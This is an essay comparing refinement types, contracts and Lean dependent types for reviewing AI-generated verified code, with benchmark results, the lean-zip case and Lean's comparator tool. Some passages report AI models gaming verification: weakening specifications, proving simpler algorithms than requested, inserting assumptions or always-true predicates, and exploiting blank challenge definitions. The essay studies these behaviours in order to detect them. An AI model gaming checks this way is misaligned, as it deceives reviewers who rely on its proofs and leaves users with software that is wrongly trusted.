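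The argument about review appears in a Hacker News comment from March 2026. The commenter, who had worked on automation in this area for more than a year, wondered whether dependent types are too powerful and heavy for people to check specifications against intent. They had found refinement types sufficient and "much easier to review". They were commenting on *Lf-lean*, a thread posted by alpaylan about a project that used AI to translate proofs from a Rocq textbook into Lean. The commenter gave no examples or measurements and did not say what kind of programs they had specified, so this one practitioner's testimony is a reason to look for better evidence.

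### What a reader sees

Jhala and Vazou begin their tutorial with errors that most programmers have met, such as a division by zero, an index past the end of an array, or a date whose day does not exist in that month. A condition on a function's type can rule out each of these. Here are two types adapted from their array example, written for lists in Liquid Haskell:

```
{-@ count :: xs:[a] -> {n:Int | n == len xs} @-}
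{-@ fetch :: xs:[a] -> {i:Int | 0 <= i && i < len xs} -> a @-}
```

`count` returns the length of a list, and `fetch` accepts only valid positions in it. A programmer who wants to call `fetch` has to read this line anyway to find out what arguments it takes. The condition involves only an index and a length, which the programmer would have to think about in any language.

Suppose a program stores `count xs` as n, tests that i is at least 0 and less than n, and then calls `fetch xs i`. The programmer doesn't have to write a proof, because the solver checks automatically that if n = len xs, 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i and i < len xs. This is true for any length. If the programmer forgets to test that i is at least 0, the solver finds a counterexample in the empty list, with n = 0 and i = −1.

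Programmers care where the conditions are written. In *User-driven Design and Evaluation of Liquid Types in Java*, Gamboa, Santos and colleagues (2021) describe LiquidJava, which adds liquid types to Java. They showed 50 people who knew Java two layouts for the same method. Five found it unacceptable to put each condition beside the parameter or result it describes, while 13 found it unacceptable to join all the conditions with arrows in a single annotation.

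LiquidJava can also describe objects that change over time, which is awkward in Liquid Haskell. A file class might look like this:

```
@StateSet({"open", "closed"})
class LogFile {
  @StateRefinement(to="open(this)")
  LogFile() { ... }

  @StateRefinement(from="open(this)")
  String read() { ... }

  @StateRefinement(from="open(this)", to="closed(this)")
  void close() { ... }
}
```

`from` is the state the object must be in before the call, and `to` is its state afterwards. The checker rejects a program that calls `close()` and then `read()`. These annotations serve the same purpose as the precondition and postcondition of a Dafny method, so refinement types and contracts look very similar for this kind of property.

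Gamboa and colleagues then tested 30 Java developers, 24 of whom knew little or nothing about refinement types. Without any explanation, the developers had to use annotated code once correctly and once incorrectly, for example by assigning a variable one value that its type allowed and one that it did not. Twenty-six succeeded with variables and 29 with methods, but only 14 with a class that had states. After a four-minute video and a page of examples, all 30 could write the state annotations for a class themselves.

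This is good evidence that people can quickly learn to read simple conditions. But the developers only had to follow the annotations, whereas a reviewer of AI-generated code has to judge whether an annotation matches what someone wanted. No one in the study read dependent types, so it also cannot show that refinement types are easier.

### Few places for meaning to hide

Liquid Haskell's default logic has no quantifiers or custom notation, which limits what a condition can contain. Type aliases and unchecked assumptions can still mislead, but a reviewer has fewer things to look up than in Lean.

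Dafny and Verus share only part of this advantage, because they allow quantifiers and any number of helper predicates. The maximum-flow contract has 15 helpers, and a reviewer could miss a mistake in any of them. Advocates' claim that restricted specifications are easier to review is therefore stronger for refinement types than for contracts.

Jhala and Vazou also argue that a team can choose how much to specify, and they compare refinements to a "tunable knob". A team might start by checking array bounds and division by zero, then add conditions on its own data types, and specify a function's full behaviour only where that seems worthwhile. The checker infers many of the intermediate types, so programmers write only the interesting ones and reviewers have less to read.

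Neon Vagabond's undated blog post *Formal methods and dependant types are a trap* compares types to a checksum. Types help people double-check code because they are smaller and simpler than the code itself. A type loses this advantage as it describes more of a program's behaviour, and a dependent type can be as complex as any program. The post quotes Simon Peyton Jones, a creator of Haskell, who thinks that a specification of everything a program should do becomes so complicated that people can no longer be confident it says what they intended.

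That is a good argument for short specifications, but not specifically for restricted languages. A complete Dafny contract can also be as long as the code, and a Lean theorem about array bounds can be a single line. A restricted language adds a limit that the author cannot exceed without using a special feature.

Evidence from interviews with Liquid Haskell users is more mixed. In *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, Gamboa, Reese and colleagues (2025) observed 12 newcomers and interviewed seven experienced users. One experienced user thought liquid types might be "nicer than dependent types" for a broad range of programmers. Another said they do the same job with less code. Both had chosen to use Liquid Haskell, so their comparisons are only slightly stronger evidence than the Hacker News comment.

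The newcomers had trouble even with short annotations. In one example, `xs` in the type referred to a whole list structure, while `xs` in the code below it referred to the plain list inside that structure. One participant looked at it in silence for three minutes before asking for help. When participants wrote types themselves, several made the postconditions too weak. For a function that removes one element from a queue, one required only that the queue get smaller, not that its size fall by exactly one. They noticed the problem only when they saw the solution.

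The supposed ease of use has not led to wide adoption either. In a post also titled *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, Fonseca says that no liquid type system has become mainstream, even among Haskell programmers, after 17 years and implementations for six languages. The interviews suggest reasons unrelated to reading specifications, including difficult installation and error messages that expose the solver's internal names.

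### Whether AI has removed the cost of proof

The argument about proof is easier to test, because researchers have measured how often AI models succeed in different languages. In 2025 the results seemed to support contracts strongly. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for generating verified code from a formal specification. The tasks came from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

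Researchers tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. For each task, they removed the code and the proof and asked a model to write both. On most tasks a model had five attempts, and it received the checker's error messages after each failure. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

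The comparison was not quite fair, because the tasks differed between languages. AI models had translated many of the specifications, and some translations changed the problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones. They also suggested that Lean scored low mostly because models had been trained on much more mathematics than program verification in Lean. The ranking also varied with the type of problem. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the models solved 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

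Zhao and colleagues avoided the largest source of unfairness by testing models on their 77 matched specifications. They also used a model to check whether each verified solution cheated and whether it implemented the requested algorithm. The table shows the share of tasks solved. For Zhao and colleagues, it counts only solutions that passed this check.

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
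| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model in each language | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs per task | 29% | 10% | 14% |

Dafny comes first in every row, but Verus does not reliably beat Lean. Before the extra check, for example, GPT-5.3 Codex had 18 verified solutions in Lean and 11 in Verus. Verus also uses contracts and an SMT solver, so these cannot fully explain Dafny's lead.

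Gemini 3 Flash's errors help explain this. In Dafny, it soon fixed its syntax and type errors, which left the remaining rounds of repair for the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds, because Verus code must follow Rust's rules as well as the verifier's. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of Dafny's success to integers of unlimited size and automatic memory management, which make programs easier to verify but are separate from how people write specifications.

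Neither benchmark includes Liquid Haskell or any other language based mainly on refinement types. Both compare contracts with Lean, so they support Fonseca's preference for liquid types only indirectly.

These results also go out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues report that on DafnyBench, where a model only has to restore missing proof hints to existing programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) tested a system that writes Dafny code, reads the verifier's errors and tries again up to 20 times. The system solved 56% of 250 programming competition problems and 28% of the 50 hardest. GPT-5.5 solved 12% of the 250 with a single attempt. The paper tested only Dafny, so the result does not show whether Lean has caught up.

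By November, Fonseca himself had doubts about favoring liquid types because they take less effort. Until a few months earlier, he writes, the trade-off had been very important because few people had the time and expertise to verify a large project in full. He thinks the leading models' "superhuman ability" to generate proofs has since reduced that advantage. He admits that his slide showing liquid types as a compromise between ordinary types and full dependent types "might no longer make sense".

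He now sees Lean as the ideal candidate for verifying a whole system, although he wants faster type checking and a better optimizer. Amazon had already moved the reference version of its access-control language, Cedar, from Dafny to Lean. The Hacker News thread began with another example, a translation that its developers say took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. One commenter was unimpressed, because the proofs already existed in Rocq and came from an introductory textbook.

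Fonseca keeps one part of the cost argument. He believes companies are selling AI output below cost, and that liquid types could become attractive again if prices rise and people need to save tokens, the units of text that models are billed for. This argument is much weaker than the original one, because higher token prices would matter only to projects that could not afford them, while expertise used to be scarce at any price.

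### Why the review argument could survive

Specifications take just as long to review when AI does most of the proof, so review becomes a larger share of the total human work. In a made-up example, a component takes 350 hours to prove and its specification takes 5 hours to review. A simpler specification that halves the review time saves 2.5 of the 355 hours, or less than 1%. If AI reduces the proof to one hour of human work, the same simplification saves 2.5 of 6 hours, or about 42%.

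AI also increases the number of specifications to review, because teams can verify programs they would previously only have tested. Fonseca expects people to stop reading source code and to gain confidence in AI-generated code in other ways. If he is right, a reviewer who misses a mistake in the specification will not catch it later by reading the code.

This favours restricted specifications only if they are faster to read for the same requirement. For sorting, the Liquid Haskell, Dafny and Lean versions took about the same effort to read. For array bounds, all three are short. A skilled author who wants to be clear can write readable specifications in any of these languages.

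The better argument applies when the author is an AI model or is not trying to be clear. If a model writes a specification in default Liquid Haskell, the reviewer knows in advance that it contains no quantifiers or new notation, and that a search will find any unchecked assumptions, whereas in Lean the reviewer has to confirm this separately. The restrictions that help the solver also help the reader, by limiting what the author could have done. But this benefit is inferred from how the languages work, and none of these studies measured it.

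### What a restricted language leaves out

Critics can reply that a restricted language makes specifications look simple by leaving out the difficult part. If the language cannot easily express a requirement, the author has two tempting options: to assume it or to omit it. Suppose a program encodes messages as packets, and decoding a packet should give back the original message. In Liquid Haskell an author could write this:

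```
{-@ measure original :: Packet -> Message @-}
{-@ assume encode :: m:Message -> {p:Packet | original p == m} @-}
{-@ assume decode :: p:Packet -> {m:Message | m == original p} @-}
```

The measure `original` is an undefined name that the solver can use in proofs. The solver can prove from these types that decoding an encoded message returns the same message. But `assume` makes it accept the types without checking either function, so the proof would still pass if `decode` always returned an empty message. A reviewer could easily overlook `assume`, even though the specification is easy to read.

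The author could instead drop both assumptions and prove only that each packet is at most 1,500 bytes long. That proof would be valid, but the property is much less important. A reviewer might see a verified function with a short, correct type and not notice that nobody has checked the decoding.

An unintended assumption can be worse. One experienced user told Gamboa and colleagues that every property in a program passed verification after the user added a new measure. The measure was the opposite of an existing one, which gave the solver a contradiction from which it could prove anything. The checker reported only success, though the user eventually worked out what had happened.

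Advocates reasonably reply that software can look for assumptions. Breen and colleagues reject any Dafny solution that contains `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:extern}` or `{:verify false}`, and they also check that the model has kept every original precondition and postcondition. Most of these checks are simple text searches. A second model looks for subtler tricks that a search can miss, such as a predicate rewritten to be always true. A search would also have missed the contradictory measure, which used none of the forbidden words.

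They can also reply that the author in the packet example did not have to assume anything. With reflection, the author can state in Liquid Haskell that `decode (encode m) == m`, and Liquid Haskell can check a proof about the real functions. In Dafny, the author can write the same statement as a lemma if both functions are pure. AI weakens this objection, because an author who doesn't have to write the proof by hand has less reason to avoid the full requirement.

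Omissions are harder to defend against, but they also occur in more expressive languages. Zhao and colleagues found that models often proved a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, they implemented union-find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, without the step that makes it fast. The specification did not require that step. Of GPT-5.3 Codex's 18 verified Lean solutions, only nine passed a check that they had not cheated and had used the right algorithm. Lean is expressive enough to require a particular running time, but these specifications did not include such a requirement.

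Breen and colleagues measured the effect of such an omission in Dafny. They converted 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, partly because Dafny's sets and maps are slow in Python, but mainly because the contracts did not limit running time and the models wrote programs that were easy to verify. None of the 127 gave a wrong answer, so the contracts had worked for the requirements they covered.

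So the objection is serious when the important requirement is hard to express in the default logic, as with the packets, but has little force when that requirement is simple, such as keeping an index within bounds. A team has to know which case it is in before it can trust a short specification, and it can't tell from the specification alone.

### Habit and power

In a footnote to his November post, Fonseca also concedes that Liquid Haskell can be as expressive as Lean when used with proof combinators, and that a Lean user who relies only on the tactic `grind` needs as little effort as with liquid types. He was comparing the languages as people typically use them.

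Proof combinators are operators for writing a proof as a chain of equations. This Liquid Haskell example proves that doubling a number twice multiplies it by four:

```
{-@ reflect double @-}
double :: Int -> Int
double n = n + n

{-@ doubleTwice :: n:Int -> {double (double n) == 4 * n} @-}
doubleTwice :: Int -> Proof
doubleTwice n
  =   double (double n)
  === double n + double n
  === 4 * n
  *** QED
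```

`reflect` lets the solver use the definition of `double`, each `===` marks a step for it to check, and `*** QED` ends the proof. The result is a theorem about a function with a handwritten proof, much like what a Lean user would write. Fonseca gives no argument for his claim that the two systems are equally powerful. The claim may be too strong for advanced mathematics, but it is reasonable for most properties of ordinary programs.

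Lean can be just as automatic. Here is the condition that the solver had to check for `fetch`, as a Lean theorem:

```
theorem index_ok (i n len : Int)
    (h₁ : n = len) (h₂ : 0 ≤ i) (h₃ : i < n) :
    0 ≤ i ∧ i < len := by grind
```

`h₁`, `h₂` and `h₃` name the hypotheses. `grind` searches for the proof automatically, using some of the same methods as an SMT solver. The author writes only the statement, as in Liquid Haskell.

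All seven experienced users in Gamboa and colleagues' interviews had difficulty when Liquid Haskell's automation stopped and they had to write proofs by hand. Liquid Haskell has no tactics to help, and two of them strongly preferred to switch to a proof assistant at that point. Another reported that checking all the proofs in a project took about five hours. One said colleagues used liquid types only for simple preconditions and postconditions. The difficulty of manual proof therefore kept most Liquid Haskell specifications simple, even when users might have wanted to specify more.

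AI removes much of that difficulty, so Liquid Haskell specifications may not stay simple. A model that can write long proofs can use reflection as freely as it uses Lean's logic. A team that wants short, quantifier-free specifications would then have to require them, for instance by using a tool that rejects `reflect` and `assume` outside approved files. A Lean team could similarly allow only approved definitions and operators in theorem statements, though it would have more features to exclude.

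## The case for dependent types

People who favour dependent types also want reviewers to read the specification and leave the proof to a machine. They think a richer logic helps because an author can state the requirement itself, in terms that many others have already checked. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues this in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He has an interest in Lean's success, but he also created Z3, the SMT solver that F* uses, so he knows the alternative well. According to slides from June 2026 on the Lean website, Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but its proofs about whole programs were too brittle because a minor edit to the code could break them. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof with proofs that people direct.

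### One language and a small kernel

De Moura wants the program, the specification and the proof in one language, so that no translation between them can introduce a mistake. He also values Lean's small trusted base, and told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that people who rely on a Lean result have to trust only the kernel. But a running program also depends on the compiler and on Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

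He also objects that "push-button" solvers return only a pass or a fail, which gives an AI model nothing to learn from, and that their proofs often break when the solver changes or an author rewords a specification without changing its meaning. The first objection is too strong, since Breen and colleagues' system repaired Dafny code using the verifier's errors.

The second complaint matters more to a reviewer. If only one of two equivalent wordings verifies, the author will probably keep that one, even if the other is easier to read. A Lean author can state the clear version as a theorem and derive it from the one that was easier to prove. A Dafny author can do the same with a lemma, though the solver may need hints again.

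### Stating the requirement directly

De Moura suggests a shortcut for writing specifications: a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification of a fast one. Here is a small example:

```
def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => (n + 1) + sumTo n

def fastSum (n : Nat) : Nat := n * (n + 1) / 2

theorem fastSum_correct (n : Nat) : fastSum n = sumTo n := ...
```

`sumTo` adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and `fastSum` uses a formula. A reviewer who is satisfied with `sumTo` doesn't have to understand the formula. This shortcut isn't unique to dependent types, because a Dafny postcondition can also require that the result equal `SumTo(n)`, and Liquid Haskell can state the same requirement through reflection.

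Lean's library, Mathlib, is a more distinctive advantage. By June 2026 it had more than 270,000 theorems, which test the definitions they use. If its definition of prime numbers had included 1, the proof that every number has a unique prime factorization would have failed. An author who writes `Nat.Prime` in a specification is therefore using a definition that has already been tested in this way.

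An engineer's blog post, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), shows how this works for ordinary software. The author wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a compression format that relies on a table. Each row holds a symbol, a number of bits to read and a baseline. The decompressor outputs the symbol, reads that many bits, and adds the baseline to get the number of the next row.

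A compressor works backwards through the data, so it knows the next row and has to find a row for the current symbol that leads there. In the post's 16-row example, the symbol B has five rows. They lead to rows 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, which together cover all 16 without overlapping. With simpler names, and a helper `LeadsTo` to shorten it, the general requirement looks like this:

```
theorem one_row_leads_there (h : buildTable accuracy probs = some t)
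    (s : Fin probs.size) (inUse : 0 < rowsFor probs[s])
    (next : Nat) (valid : next < 2 ^ accuracy) :
    ∃! row, LeadsTo t row s next := ...
```

`some t` means that the function returned a table `t` and did not fail, and `∃!` means "there is exactly one". The original theorem, which takes about ten lines, also requires that the table have the right size, that each symbol have the right number of rows, and that no row lead outside the table. Several language models could prove it in about 20 minutes, but they had to change the table-building code to do so.

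ImperialViolet calls these properties subtle assumptions that an optimized decompressor needs and that most languages leave to comments. But a function that never returns a table would also satisfy the theorem, which only describes returned tables. So would a function that swaps two rows of a correct table, because the swap preserves all four properties, yet the decompressor would then misread files from other programs. The author separately tested the function on three sample tables from the format's official description, which would expose either fault if it affected those tables.

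The post gives an English version of each property. De Moura expects AI to provide such explanations for people who can't read the formal text, and Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. The English version of one property is that the number of rows for a symbol is "correct given its probability". In Lean, "correct" means whatever the function `probCells` returns, so someone who reads only the English would not know to check that function.

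### Leaving people to check the question

On the Signals and Threads podcast episode *The Future of Programming* (2023), Richard Eisenberg, a core maintainer of Haskell, proposed dependent types as the language in which people tell an AI model what to write. A programmer would write the type of a sorting function and ask the model for a function of that type, and the compiler would check the result. Eisenberg argued that ordinary language is too imprecise for this. A comment might say that the function returns its input "in ascending order", but an input that contains the same number twice can't be put in strictly ascending order. Someone writing a formal type has to notice this and choose "non-descending".

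Minsky doubted that people would write such types. He thought they would more likely ask the model for a specification, look at it and decide that it seemed about right. Eisenberg called that "thin ice". If the person isn't expert enough to tell whether the specification is right, he said, "now we've lost", because the computer can do anything. Minsky added that people are often bad at reading code, and that much of the value of code review comes from reviewers refusing to read code that is too messy. A reviewer of specifications could likewise send back any that are hard to follow.

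Eisenberg mentioned refinement types as another way to check code against a specification, so he was not really arguing against them. He said people could call the specification language dependent types "or you could call it something else". His condition was that a person can read it.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes the case for Lean specifically. People can't keep up with the volume of text that models produce, he argues, but in mathematics they don't have to, because the kernel can check the proof while a person checks the statement. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem:

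```
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := ...
```

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Nobody needs to read those lines to know what Anthropic proved.

Miranda admits that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all". Some wrong statements are caught because they can't be proved. If the author forgot `0 < a`, the theorem would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no proof could pass. But if the author added the hypothesis `a = b`, the theorem would be true and much easier to prove, and the kernel would accept it. De Moura writes that wrong assumptions surface as proof obligations that no one can meet, which is right when a specification demands too much, but not when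 it demands too little, because the proof then passes.

Fermat's theorem is also an unusually favourable example, because its statement uses only arithmetic that most readers learned at school, whereas a program's specification usually depends on definitions written for that program. Miranda says that a person must also understand the definitions and assumptions, and he warns that shallow reading is still a problem. He is surely right that understanding all this is a much smaller task than reading a proof, but he offers no evidence on how well people do it.

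### What lean-zip's theorem covers

The best-known test of these ideas on ordinary software is lean-zip. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), this took about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then stated and proved theorems about the code, and began work on a faster version. The main theorem, with shorter names, is:

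```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := ...
```

The last line is the requirement. Given any data compressed at any level, `decompress` finishes without an error and returns the original data. According to a talk at the conference AI Engineer (2026), the proof is 32,000 lines long.

The line above it limits the data to less than 1 GiB, which someone who asked for "decompression restores the original" would probably not expect. De Moura explains that the limit came from the way the AI constructed its proof. By June, the developers had replaced this fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller sets, and the theorem now covers all data up to that size.

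The theorem does not require the compressed data to be any smaller. These two functions satisfy it:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

Requiring every output to be smaller than its input would not fix this, because no program could meet that requirement. There are 256 one-byte files but only one shorter file, the empty one, so all 256 would compress to the same output and `decompress` could not tell them apart. The same problem arises at every length. A workable requirement would have to be more complicated, for instance that the output is never longer than that of a simple reference compressor.

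The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, so `decompress` could return the wrong bytes for files compressed by other programs. zlib's test suite gives some protection against that, and the two useless functions above would fail it.

Even so, the theorem is useful because it stays the same while the code changes. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster. They could keep a change only if the proof still worked, so nobody had to inspect every rewrite in detail. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, though some other libraries were faster. A Dafny lemma could serve the same purpose as the theorem.

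### The bug in a "proved" program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes two bugs that Claude found in lean-zip, neither of which contradicted a theorem. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then told Claude to attack it. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program on more than 105 million inputs generated to make it fail.

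One bug was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size in the exabytes therefore crashed the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but it calculates this with a 64-bit number that wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If an archive lists n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and reading a longer file into them overwrites whatever is next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

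When bumbledraven (2026) shared the blog post *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* on Hacker News, a commenter called the title odd because the blogger had found no errors in the proved code. In the post's conclusion, the blogger likewise describes the lack of memory errors in lean-zip's own code as the remarkable result.

The reply is correct about the theorem, but someone who installs a "verified" library and opens a malicious archive still gets a crash. The round-trip theorem was easy to read, but it doesn't mention archives, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer could have found the gap only by listing the library's functions and checking which of them had no theorem. More precise types might not have helped either. The type of ImperialViolet's function for reading n bytes guarantees exactly n bytes if the read succeeds, but it doesn't limit memory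 use.

### Comparing the theorem posed with the theorem proved

Suppose a reviewer has read a theorem carefully and asks an AI model to prove it. The model returns thousands of lines, ending in what looks like the same theorem. But new notation or a new instance elsewhere in the file can change what those words mean. Lean's comparator tool detects such changes. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, a person first writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, along with a list of permitted axioms. The tool then does the following:

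1. It builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, which limits what any malicious code in them can do.
2. It exports both to a plain data format.
3. It checks that the theorem is the same in both, along with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the solution through Lean's kernel, and through a second, independent kernel if the user wants.

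Step 3 catches the changed meanings. The exported form includes the exact instance Lean chose for `≤`, so a solution that substitutes a different ordering no longer matches.

Step 4 also catches proofs that rely on the result of running compiled code. Lean allows such proofs, but they add the compiler to the trusted base. Trail of Bits found a text function whose compiled version disagreed with its definition, and used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the proof visibly depended on an extra axiom, which comparator rejects unless the challenge permits it.

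Comparator can't check whether the challenge expresses what the person meant. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what it means, and lists human error in the challenge among the remaining risks. Before the tool's release, Rute (2025) predicted in the discussion *FRO's new verifier* that many challenges would contain mistakes. He also pointed out that many proofs never had a challenge, so someone would have to extract one from the solution. Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, warned against extracting challenges automatically, because the method assumes that the challenge is trustworthy.

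Rute also suggested a safer procedure, in which someone restates the theorem without looking at the solution and then uses the solution to prove the restated version. This could work for program specifications too. If the two versions aren't equivalent, at least one is wrong.

When the AI writes the program as well as the proof, the challenge has to leave the program blank. Comparator allows this, but for a blank definition it checks only the name, type and axioms. Reservoir warns that solvers can exploit such challenges. If a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with "true" or "false" as the intended answer, a solver can simply answer "the Riemann hypothesis". Similarly, if a challenge contained lean-zip's round-trip theorem and left `compress` and `decompress` blank, comparator would accept functions that return their input unchanged.

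### Contracts inside Lean

Several tools now let people write contracts in the style of Dafny and have Lean's kernel check the proofs. The Lean slides describe four of them:

| Tool | What it verifies | Where the conditions go |
|---|---|---|
| Velvet | Programs in a Dafny-like language inside Lean | In the program |
| mvcgen | Lean programs written in an imperative style | In Lean theorems |
| Aeneas | Rust programs, which it translates into Lean | In theorems about the translation |
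| Anneal | Rust programs, including code that bypasses Rust's safety checks | In comments in the Rust code |

For a pure function, a contract needs only one extra definition:

```
def Meets {α β : Type} (pre : α → Prop) (f : α → β)
    (post : α → β → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ x, pre x → post x (f x)

theorem sortList_contract :
    Meets (fun _ => True) sortList
      (fun xs ys => ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs) := ...
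```

`Meets` means that for every input `x` that satisfies the precondition, the postcondition holds between `x` and the result. The sorting function accepts every list, so its precondition is `True`. Unfolding `Meets` in Lean gives essentially the ordinary theorem about sorting.

The reader now depends on `Meets` as well. If it used `∃ x` ("there exists") instead of `∀ x`, a function could satisfy any contract by meeting it on a single input. A sorting function that always returns an empty list would pass, because it handles the empty list correctly.

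Programs that change variables need a much longer definition, which must describe the effect of every command. The slides include a toy language with four commands and a rule for each. If one of these rules were wrong, every proof would be about a slightly different language.

Dafny needs such rules too, but they are in the verifier's own code, which users have to trust. In Lean they can be definitions that people read, test and prove theorems about, and every program verified with the same tool shares them. The definitions that Velvet and mvcgen add therefore replace code that users would otherwise trust without reading.

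Aeneas, by contrast, reintroduces the translation that de Moura wanted to avoid. Engineers ship the Rust program, but the theorem is about a Lean version of it. If Aeneas mistranslated something, the theorem could be true of the Lean version but false of the program people run. In return, engineers can keep writing Rust. Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, and Lorica notes that experts there remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions. Anneal lets authors assume a contract for an operation whose code it cannot analyse, so a reviewer has to look for such assumptions, just as in Dafny.

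Speed used to be a good reason to prefer Dafny. According to the slides, this kind of verification has not scaled well in proof assistants so far, and Velvet used to be about three times slower than Dafny. After its developers moved it to a new framework, Velvet was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. These results are preliminary and come from Lean's own developers, but they suggest that a contract layout no longer requires a particular kind of checker.

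These tools remove much of the reason to avoid Lean for someone who likes Dafny because its preconditions and postconditions are easy to find. They don't help someone who prefers Liquid Haskell because it allows so little in conditions by default, since a Velvet postcondition can use any Lean definition, including subtraction that stops at zero. A Velvet postcondition can also be as weak as any other.

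## The case that reading alone cannot settle it

Advocates of refinement types, contracts and dependent types all expect a person to read the specification and decide whether it is right, but they disagree about which language makes that easiest. Others doubt that reading is enough in any language, because fidelity depends on facts that the specification doesn't contain. Fedorin argues that in most software those facts come from contact with the outside world, so fidelity isn't a purely technical matter and a new programming language is unlikely to secure it.

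Suppose a shop advertises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and its checkout code has this Dafny contract, with amounts in cents:

```
method Delivery(total: nat) returns (fee: nat)
  ensures fee == 0 <==> total > 5000
```

`<==>` means "if and only if". Under this contract, a customer who spends exactly $50 has to pay for delivery, which breaks the promise in the shop's advertisement. The contract is easy to read, and it would be just as easy in Liquid Haskell or Lean. But nobody can find the mistake by reading it alone, because the advertisement is somewhere else.

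### Wrong models and impossible assumptions

Tolmach and Klaus write that a proof checker can't establish whether the specification matches the intent, or whether the formal model matches the code. If an AI model reads a TypeScript program and writes a Lean version of it, any proof is about the Lean version. They cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep its servers in agreement. Claude returned more or less the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

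Their example of a specification that misses the intent starts from a deliberately wrong piece of algebra: "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI translator turned the wrong claim into this Lean theorem:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

The translator made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because the hypothesis can never be true, Lean will accept a proof of the false conclusion. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement.

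They prefer to translate between model and code mechanically rather than with AI, since fixing one translation rule corrects every program that uses it. They also suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. yamafaktory, in *Formal*, describes a tool that does this for Lean models on a list of inputs chosen by the author. Including −7 and 3 in that list would expose a common mistake with remainders, because `-7 % 3` is 2 in Lean but −1 in Rust.

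### Why a bug report is easier to judge than a proof

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that he is fairly confident when someone reports a bug, but much less so when someone announces a verified system. A bug report describes a single case, such as "I spent $50 and paid for delivery", and anyone who knows what the shop promised can judge it. A proof covers every case, so a mistake in any definition, in the model of the program or in the prover can undermine it.

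Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but he thinks AI has weakened one of its safeguards. Researchers who announced a verified compiler or operating system used to stake their reputations on it, and other experts reviewed it and built on it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than experts can review that way. He wants people to say "formally verifying X properties of Y" instead, and to list what the proof assumes.

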